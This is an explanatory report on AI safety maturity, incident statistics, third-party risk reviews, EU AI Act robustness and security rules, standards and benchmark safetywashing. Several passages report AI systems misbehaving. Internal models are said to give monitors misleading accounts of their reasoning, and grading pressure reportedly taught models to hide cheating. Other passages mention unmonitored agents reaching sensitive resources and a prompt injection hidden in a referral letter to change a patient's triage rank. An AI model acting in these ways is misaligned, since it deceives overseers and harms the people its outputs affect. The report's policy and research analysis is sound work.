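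Broader incident counts have risen quickly. The AI Incident Database, in which human editors review reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 55% more, 362, in 2025. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which collects cases automatically from news in many languages, finds far more. It recorded 435 in January 2026 alone and averaged 326 a month over six months.

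These incident figures are a poor measure of the maturity gap. If the use of AI doubled between 2024 and 2025, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that the number per use had fallen by about a fifth. Increased news coverage may also explain some of the rise. Of the three cases from 2025 that Stanford HAI describes in detail, two involve criminals who successfully used AI to impersonate an actor and to copy a shop's website. Better robustness would not have prevented either. In the third, which is more relevant, the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and violent text soon after an update relaxed its safety filters.

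In a Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey of organisations that use AI, the share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years. Among those that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. These changes may partly be chance, because only a small part of the sample reported incidents.

### What companies disclose

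Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities produced one on their own. Stanford HAI also found that developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code. In 2020, about as many models came with open training code as without it. The most common form of access is now an API, which lets customers send queries to a model on the developer's servers.

With only API access, outside researchers can try jailbreaks, but they can't examine the model's internal activity or directly calculate which small change to an input would do the most damage. Without the training data, they can't look for poisoned examples either.

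The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI reports major gaps in disclosure about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The average can change because the index covers different companies or uses different criteria. The drop is good evidence that the 2024 improvement didn't last, but three editions are too few to show a long decline.

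Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from independent evaluators. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim for anyone worried about the pace of AI, but the redactions leave readers to take the conclusions largely on trust. In the case of the 1.97 figure, readers of the public report learned only that the factor was below two, while readers of the private version also learned that it might plausibly be higher.

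Selected outsiders have meanwhile gained access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers access to its internal systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic's 186-page August report also includes unflattering details, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights an instance in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

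Such arrangements can greatly improve the assessment of one company, but they don't give a university group the access it needs to invent a new defence or repeat somebody else's result. This lack of access is the more serious problem for the maturity of methods, since a method becomes accepted only when people other than its inventors can check it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low", from "very low" in the previous report. It considers the risk low because it thinks its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that its researchers have missed. It also expects its monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of the harm that the remaining problems could cause.

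METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but for a different reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

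How long low risk remains reassuring depends on why the risk is low. Good safeguards might still work on the next model, but if the risk is low because the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, the reassurance lasts only until somebody trains a more capable one. At the pace of 2026, that can take a few months.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Misalignment is a wider subject than robustness, explainability and security, but monitoring is a system-level control, and better explainability would make it easier to tell whether a model has unnoticed harmful tendencies.

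METR reached a similar verdict on the report's section on the risk that AI could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the corresponding section of the February report and judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases, the evaluators were more worried about the quality of the safety argument than about the models.

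### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said that rapid progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem has a technical solution, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

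OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

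Since the sources are anonymous, the article is evidence of what some well-informed people believe, but outsiders can't check the tests behind those beliefs. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. However, some company leaders have said similar things in public. OpenAI's Sam Altman has endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies in September. Such statements carry some weight because these companies profit from speed, though each would also benefit if its rivals slowed down.

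If companies hold back their strongest models, the gap will look smaller than it is, because users will have older models with better-tested safeguards while the companies use the least understood ones internally. This had already begun by July 2026, when Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5.

### The case that fast development helps

Safety work has also accelerated. Safety papers at three leading conferences grew far faster than other papers between 2019 and 2025. Safeguards have measurably improved too. For example, prompt injection succeeds less often against newer Claude models. Businesses are also better organised. Stanford HAI reports that the share without any policy on responsible AI fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Organisations' average score for putting such policies into practice rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a scale of one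 to four, where two means that an organisation is still integrating its practices.

Large models also make some safety work possible. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records of model activity. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per record, a person would have needed about 80 working years. The wider search found the four known incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. Using a Claude model to judge other Claude models is a weakness if they share blind spots, but the realistic alternative was to leave nearly all the records unread.

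Concentration also has an advantage. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a weakness once and protect every customer the same day. By contrast, the maker of the traffic-sign classifier might have to update thousands of cars, and nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

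In a reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei argues for staying at the front of the race because a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. As evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, he cites its strict safeguards against biological misuse and its support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. Calvin had listed evidence to the contrary, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risks. Amodei regards the computing deals as ordinary business and defends the change of commitment as necessary flexibility.

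This strategy is inherently difficult because the company must keep up with its rivals to influence them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition leads every leading developer to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, so he has taken a side, but his argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Safety spending can rise every year and still be too low if the models improve faster.

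Money and tools also don't guarantee that a company will notice a fault, even when it has a strong interest in the risk. Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, during which the company released several new models.

### Robustness, explainability and security compared

The pace of large-model development has probably not widened the gap between robustness and accuracy. For narrow systems like the traffic-sign classifier, it changes the technical problem little, although it may draw researchers away from them. Larger models tend to handle natural changes in their inputs better, and newer ones usually do better on the attacks that existing tests include. But the range of untested conditions has grown, because an agent that can browse, write code and send messages meets far more varied inputs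 than a classifier does. Researchers may therefore be able to measure robustness in a shrinking share of the conditions that models face.

The gap in explainability is probably widening, at least for the most advanced models. Many researchers have relied on language models' written reasoning because it is easy to obtain and read. Mills's sources describe internal models that reach complex conclusions while writing down less of the work, and that sometimes give the people monitoring them a misleading account. Hiscott and Hendrycks report concerns that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Training can contribute to the problem. Mowshowitz's discussion of Anthropic's August report highlights how much grading pressure the company had put on models' written reasoning, and earlier experiments found that such pressure can teach a model to hide its cheating.

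This is a severe form of the lag problem, because researchers could lose a method of explanation before they agree on how far to trust it. Mechanistic interpretability doesn't depend on what a model writes, but it is slow to apply to large models and requires access that few outsiders have. This verdict is uncertain mainly because much of the evidence on hidden reasoning comes from unnamed people describing models that nobody else can examine. A published test showing that newer models' reasoning is as faithful as older models' would be a good reason to change it.

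For security, the answer depends on whether one counts successful attacks per attempt or in total. On the Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injection succeeded 2.75 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. If real attacks followed the same ratio, a company that switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would suffer fewer successful attacks as long as it faced less than 2.75 times as many attempts. If it also went from ten agents to a hundred, each facing as many attempts as before, it would suffer more than three times as many successful attacks.

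## What happens when the law requires what research cannot yet deliver?

The EU has responded to immature methods by writing flexible legal requirements and then postponing them. Its AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust, secure and transparent, but it doesn't specify how robust or how secure. Technical standards were supposed to supply the details, but most weren't ready in time. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the first main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027.

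### What Articles 15 and 13 require

A system can be high-risk because people use it for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or triaging emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, a deployer.

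These requirements do not apply directly to the traffic-sign classifier. The EU plans instead to write similar requirements into existing safety laws for cars and some other products.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the legal text, sets out three requirements that apply throughout a system's life:

- Accuracy: the system must reach an "appropriate level", and the provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use.
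- Robustness: the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backups and fail-safe plans can count towards this.
- Cybersecurity: the system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

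The European Commission's *Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known circumstances that could change them. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

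This wording reflects the maturity gap. Providers must declare metrics for accuracy, but neither article mentions metrics for robustness or cybersecurity in the same way. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that accepted ones don't yet exist. The Commission's overview lists as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, but Article 13 doesn't guarantee that they will be able to.

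The requirements also differ in how much they allow for the limits of technology. "As resilient as possible" suggests that a provider who has done everything feasible about faults has done enough. Article 15 contains no such phrase about attackers, although it does require security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks. In slides from April 2025, the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, took the strict view that a high-risk system that isn't cybersecure is by definition not safe under the Act.

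### How a standard becomes proof of compliance

A harmonised standard turns a vague requirement into specific steps, and a provider who follows it gains a legal advantage. The process works like this:

1. The Commission asks Europe's standards organisations for a standard. For high-risk AI, it has requested standards in ten areas, including robustness, cybersecurity and transparency, from two organisations called CEN and CENELEC.
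2. A joint committee of the two organisations writes a draft. Experts from industry, universities and civil society take part. Commission officials attend meetings but don't write the text.
3. National standards bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft in a public enquiry.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard matches the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
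6. Authorities must presume that a provider who follows the cited standard complies with the law.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof. An authority that doubts a system has to show that it doesn't comply, instead of the provider having to show that it does.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, according to *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a standard covered data poisoning but not prompt injection, a provider who followed it would still have to prove that its defences against prompt injection were adequate.

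Providers don't have to use harmonised standards, but doing without them can be expensive. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if standards also cover all the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. *Article 41* of the Act lets the European Commission fill a gap in the standards with its own rules, called common specifications.

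### Why standards stop at accepted practice

Harmonised standards reflect the "state of the art", which here means generally accepted good practice, not the latest research. This is partly because committees write the standards by consensus, and experts who disagree about whether a new method works are unlikely to make it a requirement.

There is also good reason to be cautious about prescribing specific defences in standards. Many defences against adversarial examples looked effective until somebody tried a stronger attack. If a standard had prescribed one of them, authorities would have had to presume that systems using it were secure when they were not.

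Standards give the least help with the newest systems. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief written soon after the Act's adoption, says that techniques now move from laboratories into products so quickly that existing international standards don't address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. The JRC wanted the European standards to cover such systems, but warned that these standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every system, list every technique for robustness, or specify how to measure robustness in every case. They can instead set out how a provider should choose a test, justify the choice and document the result.

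A provider whose technology is ahead of accepted practice must therefore make its own case that it complies. In its 2023 report, the Joint Research Centre advised providers to start with a security risk assessment of the whole system and to combine proven cybersecurity practices with controls specific to AI. Even so, it warned that some high-risk systems using emerging technologies might be unable to comply.

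The JRC analysed the proposed act before any draft standard existed. Its warning is still plausible because the final Act has no general exception for problems that researchers haven't solved. A provider that can't reduce the risk to an appropriate level can't lawfully sell the system for that high-risk use, however accurate the system is. But nobody has defined "appropriate", so it isn't yet possible to say which systems this rules out.

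### The standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. They had published only one of the requested standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which was updated that month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, meaning that it covers the procedures a company uses to develop and check its systems. It doesn't set a test for a model. As in the Certification Readiness Matrix of 2022, methods for checking an organisation are more developed than methods for checking a neural network.

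The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Even if the Commission cited it the same day, providers would have less than 11 months to apply it before the December 2027 deadline.

The draft describes a process in which a provider identifies what an attacker might target, looks for vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. It has separate requirements for data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained models, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each, it covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Testers must also consider how much an attacker knows about the system.

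One principle in the standard's introduction is that AI security techniques may not be equally mature or available for every kind of system. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. Another principle is that following the standard doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks.

This flexibility makes the standard usable for new technology, but it also limits what the standard can establish. According to its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. But the general section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, and the section on threats to generative AI is about a page, compared with roughly two for each of the older kinds of attack. The sections on older attacks may also apply to language models, and a short section can be strict, but the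 difference in length suggests that the committee had more settled practice to draw on for classifiers than for chatbots and agents.

The standards for robustness and transparency were also unfinished in October. Both belong to the AI trustworthiness framework, which has one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the language models that other companies build products on. Instead, it pointed to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

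To save time, CEN and CENELEC can let a draft skip the usual formal vote if its enquiry result is positive, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, and the enquiry remains open to everyone. But a standard could still be published with a weakness that experts had pointed out in the draft.

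### Were missing standards the reason for the delay?

Lawmakers gave missing standards as one of two main reasons for the postponement. In the introduction to the amending regulation, they wrote that companies faced a heavier burden than expected because standards were late and national authorities and assessment procedures were slow to be set up. In a later passage explaining the new dates, they also cited the lack of common specifications and alternative guidance, and warned that these delays put the rules' effectiveness at risk and could greatly increase costs.

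The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the postponement as meant to prevent legal uncertainty, which missing standards and missing authorities can both cause.

None of these official explanations mentions a lack of methods for making AI robust or secure. The JRC's brief attributed slow progress to difficulty reaching consensus on what new standards should cover. Such disagreements are probably harder to settle without an accepted test, but committees also argue about costs, wording and responsibilities. The delay is therefore strong evidence that Europe lacked agreed ways to show compliance, but only indirect evidence that the underlying methods don't work.

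The main high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. These dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready. Under the regulation, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time, but if it doesn't, providers will have to comply without them.

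The amendments also clarify that if a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

The exemption spares companies from redesigning products already in use, but a provider may lose it by replacing an old model with a more robust one. A provider who leaves the weaker model in place keeps the exemption, even though the system can become less secure over time as attackers find new methods.

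### One triage tool, built in two ways

Suppose a company sells two versions of a tool that sorts emergency patients into five levels of urgency. One is a short decision tree that uses eight prepared inputs, such as age, pulse, temperature and oxygen level. The other is a language model that reads the nurse's notes and any referral letter. Annex III covers emergency triage, so both versions are high-risk and must meet the same requirements. If the software also counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the company follows the assessment procedure for medical devices.

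| Requirement | Decision tree | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tests on past patients | Tests on past patients |
| Robustness | Exact checks of every branch, within set limits | Tests on samples, plus a backup rule |
| Cybersecurity | Mostly ordinary controls | Ordinary controls, tests and tight restrictions |
| Transparency | The branch that led to the result | Documented performance and limits |

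Both versions can meet the accuracy requirement, but the company needs to choose its metrics carefully. If 50 of 1,000 patients need immediate care, a tool that never assigns the top level could still be right about 95% of patients. The company should also declare how many urgent patients the tool misses. The language model may do better on this measure because the notes contain information the tree never receives, such as "sudden weakness on one side". If the tree misses too many strokes, its accuracy may not be "appropriate", even if its decisions are easy to check.

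The decision tree has a clear advantage in robustness. Suppose one rule tests whether the oxygen level is below 92%, and the sensor can be wrong by up to two percentage points. Only readings between 90% and 94% could fall on the wrong side of that threshold, so the tool can refer those cases to a nurse to decide. It can also reject impossible entries, such as a temperature of 377 degrees. The company can check every rule this way and document the result.

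Nobody can list every way to write a medical note. The company might rewrite 500 notes in 20 ways each, with misspellings, abbreviations and different word orders. If the urgency level changes in 300 of the 10,000 rewritten notes, the measured failure rate is 3%, but this doesn't show how the model handles other wordings. A backup would help, such as a fixed rule outside the model that could assign the top urgency level to anyone with dangerously low oxygen, whatever the model's output. Article 15 explicitly allows this kind of backup.

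Security is harder still for the language model, because a referral letter could contain a hidden instruction to rank the patient as urgent. The company can limit the damage by letting the model output only a number from one to five and blocking its access to other systems. An attacker then couldn't use it to steal records, but could still change a patient's place in the queue. The backup rule wouldn't catch a stroke patient with normal vital signs whom the model wrongly ranked as low priority. The company would have to argue that nurses' checks reduce the remaining risk enough.

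It would also need help from the model's developer, since it can't examine the data used to train someone else's model. The amended Act requires the two to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The decision tree has no such supplier, and its maker can inspect the training records, read every rule and look for any that make no medical sense.

The tree can satisfy the transparency requirement by displaying the rules that led to each result. The language model can generate a reason, but it may not be the real one. The company can instead tell hospitals how accurate the model is, for which patients it does worse and when staff should ignore it. This may satisfy Article 13, which requires information about explanations only where applicable. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, part of the Act's introduction, says that deployers should be able to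 understand how a system works, so an authority that gave weight to it could ask the company for more.

*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, helps show where the two versions differ. Both could pass its yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented error rates, completed robustness tests and set up alerts for falling performance. Other questions require judgement, such as whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. The company can convincingly answer yes to that question for a tree with eight inputs, but not for a model that accepts any text.

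The decision tree is therefore easier to defend to an authority, but it may not be the better tool for patients. If the language model correctly identified many more strokes, a hospital might reasonably prefer it despite the weaker proof. The Act neither bans the language model nor specifies how much extra accuracy would justify the added uncertainty.

### Is the Act too vague, too weak or too strict?

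The most basic criticism is that the requirements are unclear. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on both properties. Article 15 gives no measure of an "appropriate level" and sets no limit on how much a system may vary and still perform "consistently". If the triage tool's accuracy falls from 92% to 89% during a flu epidemic, the company can't tell from the text whether it has broken the law.

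Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while most research tests models. A published robust accuracy score for the triage model wouldn't include the benefit of the backup rule or the nurse. A provider might also reasonably claim that a system is robust but have no research method for measuring how much each safeguard contributes. Nolte and colleagues offer their analysis to help the people who write standards and guidelines, so they treat the problem as one that clearer guidance can reduce.

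Some vagueness is unavoidable, since a fixed limit that suited a triage tool could be absurd for software that scores exams. Vague wording also lets the requirements become stricter as methods improve, without a new law. But companies, authorities and courts may disagree for years about what the wording means.

Other critics doubt that standards will solve this. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, argues that the Act's cybersecurity requirements lack detail and that ENISA has only an advisory role. She also objects that CEN and CENELEC, which receive the Commission's standardisation requests, sit on the forum that advises the Commission on them. The Commission can write common specifications itself, but she sees too little outside participation in that process and no timetable for updates.

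Later events have resolved some of this. The draft standard is much more detailed than Article 15, and its committee plans to start on the next versions of the AI standards as soon as it publishes the current ones. The final text of Article 15 includes adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which can target a system in use, although Casarosa thought the article covered only attacks during training.

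Her broader concern remains valid because following a standard gives a provider legal protection even if the technical protection is modest. Buyers may take compliance as a sign that a product is secure, although the draft rules out any such guarantee. If a provider has followed a cited standard, an authority that suspects a weakness must prove that the system doesn't comply, and for language models it may have no accepted test for proving this.

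In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo makes the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks lawmakers only gave themselves more time.

This is largely right about Article 15, whose requirements the amendments left in place, but less convincing about the amendments as a whole. They narrow the definition of a safety component, which takes some AI features out of the high-risk category, and move machinery into the group of products that the Act covers only indirectly. They also confirm that a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital elements.

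Whether the Act demands too much depends on how authorities interpret it. If they accepted any documented effort, nearly every provider could comply, but patients would gain little. Requiring a language model to withstand every attack would make compliance impossible. The draft standard is closer to the lenient interpretation because it allows justified alternatives. Authorities haven't yet enforced the requirements, so no decisions show which interpretation they will adopt.

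### A Swiss scheme and Germany's A5

Outside the EU, researchers and a certification company in Switzerland have tried to connect legal requirements to specific technical tests. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and identified 95 technical methods for assessing AI models. Their scheme breaks each property into objectives and lists ways to meet them. For a decision tree, one way to meet an explainability objective is to show the chosen branches beside the output.

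The scheme has 139 objectives, of which 62 concern human oversight, 36 reliability, 29 transparency and only five cybersecurity. These counts suggest that the team found more to specify about human supervision than about resisting attacks, though they don't measure importance, since one objective can be much broader than another. Forster and colleagues also found that software developers had created many tools for testing robustness and explainability largely without regard to certification, and it isn't entirely clear whether these tools are suitable for showing compliance. The team designed the scheme partly around the AI Act, so it isn't an independent alternative to the EU's approach.

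Germany's BSI has taken a more general approach with A5, its draft audit framework. According to usd, the first criteria form a baseline for any technology or application, so an auditor would apply the same criteria to both versions of the triage tool. The audit method follows C5, the BSI's existing criteria for cloud services, and the international auditing standard ISAE 3000.

Auditors already know how to use these methods, which could make A5 quick to adopt. But general criteria can't determine how many rewritten notes a company should test or what failure rate is acceptable. A5 also isn't a harmonised standard, so a company that passed an A5 audit could use the results as evidence but would still have to prove it complied with the AI Act.

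## What could narrow the gap?

Laws can require robust and explainable AI, but somebody still has to invent the methods, agree on the tests and persuade developers to use them. Public funding can help with the methods and tests, and mandatory reporting could give developers more reason to use them. Developers can also avoid some of the problems by choosing simpler models. AI systems that do research could speed up much of this work, but mainly where a computer can check the results.

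### Publicly funded research

Public money can pay for work that gives no company an advantage over its rivals, such as shared tools for testing defences. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, now completed, supported a software library of attacks and defences, and a testbed called Armory for running attacks against defences under the same conditions. It also produced APRICOT, a dataset of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Such patches are a more realistic threat than changes to individual pixels.

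GARD's tools make it easier to discover that a defence fails, but they don't provide one that works, and they help only developers who use them. Musser and colleagues wanted governments to provide test beds or make security audits possible, as well as write standards. But most of their recommendations concern companies' processes, culture and awareness, because they thought the problem might be as much social as technical.

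The latest international attempt to set research priorities came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. They cover four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society resilient to failures. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The priorities most relevant to the maturity gap include:

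- benchmarks that better predict how reliably AI agents do real work
- tests that still work when a model can recognise that it is being tested
- ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable, so that people can monitor it
- defences against prompt injection
- safeguards that survive when somebody retrains an open model

Narrowing the gap sometimes depends on more than research. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, and say the main constraints are a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. They also say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

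The consensus is a research agenda that doesn't commit anyone to funding the work. It covers only general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Even if funders followed it closely, the traffic-sign classifier would benefit only indirectly.

### Shared tests and safetywashing

Mandatory reporting would address the weak incentive to publish results on anything except capability. If every developer had to run the same security tests and publish the scores, a company that had invested in defences could prove it to customers. The danger is that some safety scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this could happen:

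1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale.
2. They calculated the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no consistent relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

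Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score for image models. The language capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at that level is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
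|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Correct labels for difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Correct answers to questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Few common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Correct answers despite altered wording | 45.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Few successful attacks | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Correct labels despite deliberate pixel changes | −41.8% |
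| WMDP, biosecurity part | Little knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability or training compute. The robustness results fit the pattern that more accurate models usually handle natural changes better, but often don't handle deliberate attacks better. Explainability is missing from the table because Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established benchmarks.

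A property can be important even if it correlates highly with general capability. A self-driving car needs to recognise road signs in difficult images, whether that ability comes from safety research or from a larger model. But developers will probably improve this ability anyway, so a funder with limited money may achieve more by supporting research on preventing jailbreaks.

The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a test measures safety or capability. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If a model always states confidence c and is right with probability p, its score is

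(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that is 95% confident and right 90% of the time is slightly overconfident, but scores 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks better calibrated, but only because it is more accurate. In tests by Ren and colleagues, Brier scores on language questions had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that kept only the calibration part.

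One recommendation is that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Advice on how to use a benchmark isn't enough, because companies can ignore it. For example, the social bias benchmark BBQ includes unambiguous questions as an ordinary question-answering comparison. Scores on these questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result.

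Later work found that safety benchmarks can mislead in other ways. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score is

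2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B was best at not completing harmful tasks, but second worst at resisting prompt injection and worst at recognising harmless records. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so this disagreement doesn't invalidate them, but no single one can measure safety as a whole.

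Wang and colleagues also show that correlations are unreliable when the sample is small. Two of the measures seemed to conflict among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. The weaker correlations in *Safetywashing* come from only 26 chat models, so they also deserve caution.

A reporting rule would work better if it required several tests, including deliberate attacks, and specified how to score them. The scores would still describe only part of a product's safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety depends on the users and the setting as well as the model, since the knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone cause harm.

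### Simpler models for high-stakes decisions

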